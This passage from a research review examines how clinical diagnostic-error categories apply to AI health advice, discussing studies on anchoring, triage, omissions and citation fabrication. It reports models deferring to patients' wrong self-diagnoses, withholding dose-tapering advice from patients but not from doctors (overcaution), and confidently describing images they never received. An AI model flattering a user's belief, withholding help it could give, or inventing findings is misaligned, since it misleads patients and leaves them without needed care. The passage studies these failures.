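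*CLIMB* (2026), by Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, also found anchoring in medical interviews, where a model questions a simulated patient who may have several diseases at once. In one test, each patient had two diseases, and GPT-5.6 interviewed the patient twice, starting once with the findings of each disease. GPT-5.6 anchored on the disease that the opening findings suggested and kept asking about it. It usually noticed the second disease only if a finding already in view suggested it. Because both diseases were present, stronger evidence cannot justify a preference for whichever came first. Stopping after the first disease is also search satisficing, and this experiment does not distinguish it from anchoring.

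The order of findings can also affect when a model answers. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the findings that came before the decisive one in their cases, the timing of the models' answers changed, although the evidence was the same. In OncoRounds, one model settled early on an infection and, according to the AI that labelled its reasoning, kept that diagnosis through all three rounds, missing a relapsed bone marrow disease.

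### A misleading detail in the case

Researchers can test whether distracting details mislead language models by using vignettes that have already misled doctors. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 42 vignettes from five earlier experiments with 265 medical residents. In one vignette, a patient with stomach cancer also smokes, takes anti-inflammatory painkillers and has a father who had a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest a peptic ulcer. Other vignettes describe the patient as aggressive or distrustful. The last two experiments test availability bias. Their vignettes were unchanged, but the reader had first assessed a case that looked similar or a Wikipedia article about a similar disease.

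The table gives the share of correct diagnoses without and with the misleading information.

| Misleading information | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting finding at the beginning | 0.54 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.25 |
| Distracting finding at the end | 0.54 → 0.44 | 0.58 → 0.34 |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 0.64 → 0.54 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 0.51 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
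| Similar case seen beforehand | 0.55 → 0.39 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Wikipedia article read beforehand | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

Misleading details in the case lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by an average of 21 points and the residents' by 12. Seeing a similar case or article beforehand had no effect on ChatGPT, even when Schmidt and colleagues told it to keep the earlier case in mind. They suggest that ChatGPT is misled only by information it treats as part of the patient's history.

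The evidence is limited, though. ChatGPT had eight cases to diagnose in one of the availability experiments and four in the other. One extra mistake in eight would produce the fall from 0.63 to 0.50. Repeating the same vignettes, as Schmidt and colleagues did, shows how variable the answers are but adds no new cases. In the Wikipedia experiment, ChatGPT received only a link, and the results don't show that it read the article. Both versions of ChatGPT are also several generations old.

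Norman's objection to the students' experiment applies here too, because painkillers and a family history of ulcers do make an ulcer more likely. A patient's bad manners are a better test, since they usually have little to do with which disease the patient has. ChatGPT 4.0 did worse with disruptive patients too, but the differences were small.

More recent models vary widely on misleading cases. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital, 24 of which had misleading initial findings. Each model answered each case three times, and two emergency physicians scored its diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or below on any of these counted as a failure. On the misleading cases, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each failed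 6.9 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 9.7 percent, DeepSeek V3.1 22.2 percent, Grok 4 23.6 percent and GPT-5.1 26.4 percent.

Reasoning ability did not predict these results. The reasoning models GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had the two highest rates, but DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, had one of the lowest. R1 did much better than V3.1, which is built on the same base model, but Liu and colleagues don't attribute that difference to reasoning because the two also differ in how their developer trained them.

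One case was a 76-year-old man whose slurred speech and weakness on one side suggested a stroke. He actually had a tear in the aorta, which caused a difference in blood pressure between his arms, and the usual stroke drugs could have killed him. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 attributed the difference to a less dangerous condition. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro got the case right twice, but their third answers missed the tear and recommended the stroke drugs.

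The evidence does not show that all these failures were anchoring. The researchers had no version of each case without the misleading findings, so they could not tell whether a model would have failed anyway. GPT-5.1 failed slightly more often on rare diseases (28.8 percent) than on the misleading cases, so its high failure rate on the misleading cases may reflect general unreliability. The margins of error are also wide because there were only 24 cases, and no doctors took the same test.

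When irrelevant details mislead a model, its answer may not look wrong to the user. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to a graduate economics exam. The models' accuracy and the share of answers with correct reasoning both fell sharply, but the explanations stayed just as coherent.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) uses "anchoring" more broadly still, applying the term "narrative anchoring" to a change in diagnosis that depends on how a patient tells the story. Eight of eleven models chose Pick's disease when the researchers retold one dementia case in a clinical voice, and eight chose Lewy body dementia when they retold it in a voice with cultural detail. "Framing bias" is a better term for this, because the researchers changed the manner of telling and not the order of the facts.

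### A patient who has already decided

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested how models respond to a patient who persistently believes a wrong diagnosis. They used 1,273 questions based on US licensing exams and had GPT-4o-Mini play the patient. In the biased version, the patient believed the most plausible wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it, without leaving out contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of the four answers.

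All six models were less accurate with the biased patient. The drop ranged from 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39.0 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, which fell from 64 percent to 25, no better than guessing. GPT-4o fell from 82.3 to 73.8 percent. Depending on the model, 47 to 81 percent of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one in three expected by chance. That benchmark is too low, because the patient believed the most tempting wrong answer, which the models would probably have chosen more often than the others anyway. A better benchmark would be how often they chose it with the unbiased patient.

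Instructions had limited success. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about patient bias or telling them to separate facts from opinions helped some models and made others worse.

Zuo and colleagues also had a second model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis. With the biased patient, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and lowered it by one point for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since accuracy also rose with the unbiased patient. The accuracy gap between the two patients is therefore a better measure of resistance to bias. Using o1-mini narrowed this gap from 39.0 to 14.8 points for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo but widened it from 8.5 to 12.4 for GPT-4o, so having a second model read the same slanted conversation is only a partial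 remedy.

All these models are old, and few real patients are that insistent. The biased patient also presented the facts with a different emphasis, so the experiment can't separate the effects of deference and framing. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) separated them in *The Patient Is Always Right?*. They gave nine models 1,391 cases and asked for a ranked list of five diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then pushed back for three turns without adding any medical facts. The patient believed the diagnosis was a disease similar to the right one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had made up.

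When the disease a patient suggested was similar to the correct one, models moved it to the top of the list in 32.1 percent of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then the current free versions of widely used chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one in 2.8 percent of conversations. The older Gemma-3-27B did so half the time.

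Counting only these cases understates the problem, because models often switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 percent of conversations about a similar disease. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, models changed their leading diagnosis 65 percent of the time on average. Only patients who claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors had a stronger effect.

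Changing a diagnosis isn't always harmful, because the first one may have been wrong, so loss of accuracy is a better measure of harm. After three turns of pressure in favour of a similar disease, the models' accuracy on the exam-based cases fell by between 11 and 32 points. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off thinking modes, and their patients used more medical language than most people would.

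### One cause or several?

The three failures often occur together. If the man with angina begins by saying that it's just heartburn, his remark comes early, is prominent and states his own opinion. Zuo and colleagues suggest that a patient's self-diagnosis first anchors the model and that the model's tendency to agree then reinforces the anchor. The three failures may share a cause, since in each case some part of the text has more influence than it should.

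Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found signs that misleading context causes errors in more than one way. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either an invented medical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21 percent of the time after the invented claim and 49 percent after the assertion. The other two models also chose it more often after the assertion.

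To see when the misleading sentence took effect, the researchers took 40 written chains of reasoning in which a small model, R1-14B, had reached the wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each chain at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish. When the sentence was an invented claim, the probability of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. When it was an assertion, this happened nearly three quarters of the way through. The invented claim seems to have shaped the reasoning itself, while the assertion seems to have acted closer to the conclusion. However, the test involved only one model, and ordinary reasoning may also settle on an answer late.

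The assertion moved GPT-5.4's answers by 71 points when it came from an authority but by only 4 when it came from the patient. The small effect of the patient's assertion seems to conflict with the results of Manoranjan and colleagues, but their patients kept objecting for three turns. Persistent disagreement may influence a model more than the patient's opinion does.

Nobody has yet tested all three failures with the same models and cases. Researchers could vary when the man mentions the stairs, whether he has had an ulcer, and whether he insists that he has heartburn. A common cause would be likely if the same models were most affected by all three changes and one remedy reduced all three effects.

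### Verdicts

The order effect partly carries over from diagnostic error research to AI advice. It keeps the clinical meaning of anchoring, and it passes the test of controlled change when the model conducts the interview or search itself. The triage study gives little reason to extend this result to models that read a finished conversation, and the prompting remedies tested in that study failed. It is still unclear whether the order effect passes the agreement test, because the annotators who agreed that GPT-4's cancer answers showed anchoring did not require any later evidence to apply the label.

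The error of being drawn to a misleading detail also carries over in part, but it fits the category of a salient distracting finding rather than anchoring. A reader can check whether the answer names the diagnosis that the detail suggests. Linzmayer and Elhadad's invented claims provide the controlled change, and much of Norman's objection does not apply to these claims because a model with sound medical knowledge should reject them. On present evidence, availability bias does not carry over. The experiments by Schmidt and colleagues are the only direct test here, and they showed no effect.

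When a model adopts the user's diagnosis, the closest clinical category is patient cueing, not anchoring. Ly and colleagues use the term for patients who frame their symptoms as a particular disease. The category partly carries over to AI advice because it has an observable definition and the error changes with what the patient claims. An anchored doctor keeps a diagnosis that new evidence should have changed, whereas a deferential model gives one up without any new evidence. Telling a model to reconsider its first diagnosis could therefore reduce anchoring but make deference worse.

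## Misjudged urgency and omitted advice

Suppose the man with the burning chest discomfort mentions the stairs in his first message. The chatbot replies that this could be angina and suggests that he bring it up at his next check-up. It had the critical fact and identified a possible cause, but its advice could leave him without care for months. The DEER taxonomy has codes for clinicians who give an important finding too little weight and for those who misjudge how urgent an illness is. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case requires.

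### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well it judged urgency (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They used 30 scenarios by clinicians, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory values. Each of these 60 versions had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark from a friend or relative. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

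Three physicians set the correct urgency levels from clinical guidelines, agreeing with a kappa of 0.90. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In the other half, ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the middle levels. It was right in 93 percent of responses about patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks and 77 percent of those about patients who needed to see one within two days. For patients who could stay at home, it was right in only 35 percent of responses, mostly because it told them to see a doctor. In 33 of the 64 responses about emergencies (52 percent), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

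One of the emergency cases was a 36-year-old man with asthma who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version, the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health's response described the raised level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then gave the reasoning that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that he was "still speaking in full sentences", and did not advise him to go to the emergency department.

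The 52 percent is an average across only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 88 percent of its asthma responses and 16 percent of its ketoacidosis responses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never under-triaged. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will progress. The results fit this conclusion, but two illnesses are limited evidence for it.

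All five ketoacidosis failures came from the version with laboratory values. Some of those replies described normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring, so the added values may have led the model to discount the danger. In the asthma case, failures were slightly less common with measurements (13 of 16 responses) than without (15 of 16), so the test does not establish that measurements make under-triage more likely.

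### A friend's opinion

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report an anchoring effect. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation changed in 32 of 240 responses when a friend or relative made a remark, compared with 8 of 240 without one. After adjusting for differences between vignettes, they estimate an odds ratio of 11.7 (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6).

Some of the remarks raised a false alarm, and only 21 of the 40 changes went towards less urgent care. The paper's summary, however, describes the result as the effect of friends and family playing down symptoms, with most changes towards less urgent care. Eight of the 40 changes happened without any remark. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases with a single correct level, remarks had no significant effect.

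The result shows that other people's opinions can shift a borderline recommendation in either direction, but not that a friend's reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. "Patient cueing" describes this effect better than "anchoring".

### OpenAI's objection and a replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that people are meant to answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required one recommendation from one message. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that the chatbot is unlikely to do better with real users, because they give less complete information than the vignettes did.

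In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the question format affects triage results. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the race, sex and other variants, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. One condition kept the original format, which required a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. In others, they rewrote the case as a patient might describe it and either let the model answer freely or asked for a single letter. Two AI judges converted the free answers into letters.

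The table shows how many of 12 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. Where the two judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

| Emergency vignette | Original format | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory values | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
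| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triaged overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text answers seem less dangerous than ChatGPT Health's when read in full, although they scored similarly. When the ketoacidosis case had no laboratory values, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they scored advice to be seen the same day as "within 24 to 48 hours". Of the 48 free-text answers about emergencies, 34 made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient had to check or report.

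Format can also have the opposite effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested a different asthma case, which AI models had generated under a physician's direction. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter attempts and all 25 of the free ones, while two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) similarly found that multiple choice helped some small open-weight models and hurt another.

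The 52 percent is therefore not a stable property of language models, and OpenAI's criticism of the forced choice has some merit. However, the forced choice alone does not explain the asthma failures, because the six models also did badly on the symptoms-only version when they could answer freely. Physicians disagree about whether the asthma recommendations were errors. The physician who audited the replication did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, and rated a sampled same-day recommendation as appropriate and safe. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies missed by the chatbot they tested. Neither study covers the version that OpenAI released to US users on 23 July and described in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

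### Reassured by a missing sign

The pattern in the asthma replies also appeared in a much larger group of models. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to help write 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. The 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence.

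The researchers found that the chatbots' explanations for these failures often acknowledged that the person was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but justified waiting because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. ChatGPT Health had likewise treated a man's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In both studies, the model identified a danger but discounted it because a more familiar sign of an emergency was absent.

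Of these chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. The vignettes made the task easier than usual, because each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words. But the correct answers were less certain than in the Mount Sinai test. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.50.

Under-triage rates vary widely with the cases tested. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered 30 high-risk questions about depression in older people. GPT-5.5 Instant under-triaged 17 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 27 percent and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 37 percent. On 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports rates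 of 8 percent for ChatGPT-5.5, 16 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 percent for Grok 4.1. Both question sets include many dangerous cases by design, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies closer to practice, found under-triage rates of 2 to 17 percent, and the studies attributed no serious harm to the tools.

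### Scoring what a reply leaves out

Correct advice can also fail by leaving out something a patient needs. In the Mount Sinai test, a 27-year-old man told ChatGPT Health that he had thought about taking an overdose. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when he added that his blood tests were normal. Normal blood tests do not make suicide less likely. The banner is part of the platform, however, so the fault may lie in separate software rather than in the model's judgement.

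Most medical benchmarks would not register such an error because they score only the answer a model gives. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that also scores omissions, and they expanded it in 2026. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The researchers used AI models to propose sensible and harmful actions for each case, and physicians checked the lists, which totaled 4,249 actions.

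Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain. The further a rating is from 5, the greater the possible harm, so omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

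In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. Its plan, as abridged in the paper, includes a dangerous step and omits the referral, so a single misjudgement can produce both kinds of error.

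NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. In an invented example, a case calls for one action of severe importance, two of moderate importance and four of mild importance, with a total weight of 44. A plan that omits only the most important action covers 20/44 of the weight, or 45 percent. A plan that omits only the four mildly important ones covers 40/44, or 91 percent. If the second plan also recommends something moderately harmful, appropriate actions make up 40/48 of the weight of its recommendations, or 83 percent. The main score combines the 91 and 83 percent into 87 percent.

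Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than that of any system tested.

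That comparison is less flattering than it sounds. Doing nothing can only produce omissions, so just 37 percent of the cases contained an action whose absence could do severe harm. If four fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed such an action in roughly half of the cases that had one:

0.8 × 24.6 ÷ 37 ≈ 0.53

Some of the omissions would be less serious in practice than they appear. Wu and colleagues describe their AI grader as very strict, since it often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the reply might arrange anyway, though a patient would be less likely to. The grader nevertheless agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78).

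The benchmark also contains ten altered versions of each case, with changes that physicians judged should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every system did worse on these versions, though scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models. Part of this decline may come from the measure. The researchers plotted each system's worst score as the number of versions grew, and a worst score tends to fall with more attempts even if the changes have no effect. Testing the original wording the same number of times would show how much of the decline is due to the changes.

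Harmful recommendations are less common than omissions in NOHARM, but they do occur in clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a system that advised clinicians in African primary care. Reviewers found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 responses (7.8 percent) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases and to ignore it in the other 48, a check that is missing when a person uses a chatbot without a clinician.

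### Different answers for patients and doctors

A model may omit advice because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it withholds the advice from patients as too risky. Gringras (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *IatroBench* by asking models the same questions as a patient and as a doctor. Gringras, a physician, wrote scenarios in which the medically useful answer conflicts with the caution that developers train into models. The benchmark has 60 scenarios and scores omission from 0 to 4 and commission from 0 to 3.

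In one scenario, a patient has taken a high daily dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor will not prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. The patient has ten days of pills left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give a dose-reduction schedule. It explained the danger of stopping suddenly, listed signs of an emergency, and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, all five replies included a schedule.

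Claude evidently could produce a schedule, but it is debatable whether withholding it from the patient was wrong. A psychiatrist can prescribe more of the drug and monitor the patient. The replies to the psychiatrist warned against completing the reduction in ten days, which is also too short according to the benchmark's model answer. No guideline endorses the plan in that answer. But a patient who does not get a prescription will run out of pills, and Claude's reply to the patient does not explain how to use those they have left.

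Across 22 such pairs, the omission scores of five models were on average 0.38 points worse for patients than for doctors. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, did this scoring, and its scores showed the largest gap for Claude itself (0.65). When Gemini 3 Flash, an independent judge, did the scoring, the average gap was 0.22 points, with almost no gap for Claude (0.06) and a large one for Llama 4 (0.83). With two further judges, the overall gap was small enough to be due to chance.

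A checklist of necessary actions gives firmer evidence. For actions that conflict with a model's caution, such as giving the dose schedule, the models covered 69 percent when a patient asked and 82 percent when a doctor did. For other actions, the figures were 71 and 73 percent. A scorer who was generally harsher on replies to patients would have lowered the patient scores for both kinds of action. However, Claude alone graded the checklists, which covered only eight pairs of questions. The two versions of a question also differed in wording and sometimes in clinical detail, so the asker's profession may not fully explain the gap.

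IatroBench also shows how a scoring rule can hide omissions. Claude's detailed review found omissions in 551 replies, but Gemini 3 Flash found none in 477 of them. Gemini's scoring rules capped the omission score at 1 if a reply offered at least one practical way forward, such as a referral to the emergency department. Two physicians who applied the same rules agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better judge would not have solved the problem.

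These scores do not measure how often models withhold advice in ordinary conversations, because Gringras kept only scenarios that had made at least four models too cautious in a trial run, plus a few controls in which caution was correct.

### When caution withholds help

Premature closure makes "see a doctor" look like the safe reply, because the model commits to nothing. Yet a referral protects only someone who can get care in time. Let q be the probability that the person does, H the harm if they don't and have no other advice, and R the average harm from advice that might be wrong. A referral alone has an expected loss of (1 − q)H. Adding advice for the meantime is better when

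R < (1 − q)H

If H is 100 and R is 8, a person with a 95 percent chance of getting care is better off with the referral alone, which has an expected loss of 5. For a person with a 60 percent chance, the referral alone has an expected loss of 40, and the model should add the advice. These invented numbers show why the same cautious reply can suit one person and fail another. The patient with ten days of pills had already described several routes to care that were closed. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt, which told models that withholding judgement was always safer, works for an exam question but would be a poor rule here.

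A person who can see a doctor tomorrow may still need more than a referral. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice, includes a person whose chest pain has lasted three days and gets worse when they lie down. A sample reply recommends seeing a doctor or going to urgent care as soon as possible, mentions stress and muscle strain, and tells the person not to worry too much. It gets a low score because it ignores the effect of lying down, which points towards inflammation around the heart or a problem with the oesophagus. The referral is sound, but the reassurance could persuade the person to delay seeking care.

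A model can often avoid both premature closure and omission by giving conditional advice. The replies about ketoacidosis in the replication did this by naming the likely danger, saying what to check, and making the next step depend on the result. Many of these replies counted as under-triage on the four-letter scale, so developers who train a model against such a scale may discourage this kind of advice.

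### Safety-netting

Safety-netting also relies on conditional advice. It tells a person which changes to watch for, by when, and what to do if they occur. For example, an AI could tell the man with angina to see a doctor this week, and to call an ambulance if the discomfort comes on at rest or lasts more than 15 minutes. This would help him more than advice to see a doctor if things get worse.

Current models often give incomplete safety-netting advice. Xiao and colleagues assessed this advice on 60 of their questions about depression in later life and found it complete in 73 percent of answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, 63 percent from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50 percent from Doubao. Asking for warning signs may help. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the prompt explicitly requested them, and none of 90 answers to questions about recovery from back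 surgery omitted a needed recommendation to seek care. However, the researchers did not test the models without that request.

A chatbot's advice on what to do if symptoms get worse (its safety net) can also be too weak. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini what to do now and what to do if the symptoms got worse. It usually recommended self-care for a sudden, severe headache. In many urgent cases, it didn't recommend emergency care even if the symptoms got worse. This is weak evidence about chatbots in general, because the model was small and old and Harada had told it to respond as a layperson.

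Doctors' safety-netting advice is not always specific either. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* examined 93 examples from recorded calls with British family doctors. About 65 percent contained specific elements, but advice given at the end of a call was mostly generic. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, who judged completeness against a standard for each question.

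### Verdicts

The category of misjudged urgency applies in part to AI advice. A reader can compare the recommended level of care with the level that physicians chose, without guessing at the model's reasoning. The category passes the agreement test on the Mount Sinai vignettes, although agreement among the clinicians who rated the psychiatric cases fell below the minimum. It passes the test of controlled change if a change of answer format counts, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under-triaged the same asthma case far more often when they had to answer by choosing a letter.

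The narrower DEER category, in which a model identifies a warning sign but gives it too little weight, cannot yet be applied to AI advice. The category is clearly defined, but the evidence comes from explanations of wrong responses, so nobody knows how often models identify similar grounds for reassurance and still send the patient to the emergency department. The explanations may also not reflect what determined the answer. Researchers could test this by removing the remark about speaking in full sentences from the asthma case and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Physicians would need to judge both versions, because the ability to speak indicates how severe an attack is.

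The categories of omission and commission both apply in part to AI advice. NOHARM defines them by a list of actions, and its grader and physicians agree well on which actions a reply contains. Controlled comparisons support omission more strongly, because the models in IatroBench covered fewer of the sensitive actions when a patient asked. Missing safety-netting belongs under omission, since NOHARM treats advice about when to return as an action. These findings don't show whether remedies that reduce doctors' omissions also work for models, and a remedy that only makes models more cautious could make their omissions worse.

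## Failures that the clinical categories do not cover

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the burning chest discomfort that his electrocardiogram looks normal, although he has never had one. The DEER taxonomy has codes for tests that nobody ordered and results that a clinician misread, but none for nonexistent results. Research on diagnostic error deals with honest mistakes, and a doctor who recorded a nonexistent result would be falsifying a record. A language model, however, can produce such a result without anybody intending to deceive.

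### Invented facts and sources

Fabrication means presenting a fact, finding or source that does not exist. Sources are the easiest of these to check. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three models without web search, asking each for references on ten topics in the intensive care of brain patients. Two specialists looked up all 300 references and found that half of Grok-4's did not exist, compared with 27 percent of GPT-5.3's and 8 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites an early study that found fabrication rates of 55 percent for GPT-3.5 and 18 percent for GPT-4.

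Seifi and Seyfi's task made invention likely. They told the models not to invent anything but also to supply exactly ten recent references from memory, so a model that could supply only six real ones had to break one of the instructions. The ten other models in Naser's own test gave no references unless asked, and then fabricated between 11.4 and 56.8 percent of them. Search tools do better. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten, but 17 percent of ChatGPT-5's references in longer lists did not exist.

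When a model is given the sources, the usual problem is incomplete support. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Searching the same sections for better quotations raised Claude's figure to 85.1 percent, so the guidelines did support most of its other claims. Unsupported claims remain common with harder material. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of about 30 percent for the best system it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, in long conversations about law, medical guidelines, research and code.

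A model can also describe an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. A patient whose photo failed to upload might never find out, because the reply reads like one based on a real photo.

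*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) repeated the experiment with three newer models and varied the patient's stated age, sex and race. When a 65-year-old white man asked about his "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. In 62 of those, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the error more understandable, though Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never made it. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude declined to give a diagnosis all 100 times.

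### Different answers to the same case

An AI is inconsistent when it recommends different actions for the same facts, whether the question is repeated exactly or reworded. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models uses "repeatability" for agreement between answers under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement under different conditions.

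*ALLMTS* (2026) reports a test of repeatability in triage, with 50 scenarios and ten runs of each. A language model with web search changed its urgency rating at least once in 13 scenarios, or 26 percent. A system that worked through clinical guidelines step by step was right in all ten runs for 47 scenarios. The 26 percent may sound worse than it is, because the chance of seeing at least one change grows with the number of runs. If every run had a 3 percent chance of departing from the usual answer, the share of scenarios with a change would be

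1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

With five runs it would be 14 percent, so two such figures are comparable only if they rest on the same number of runs.

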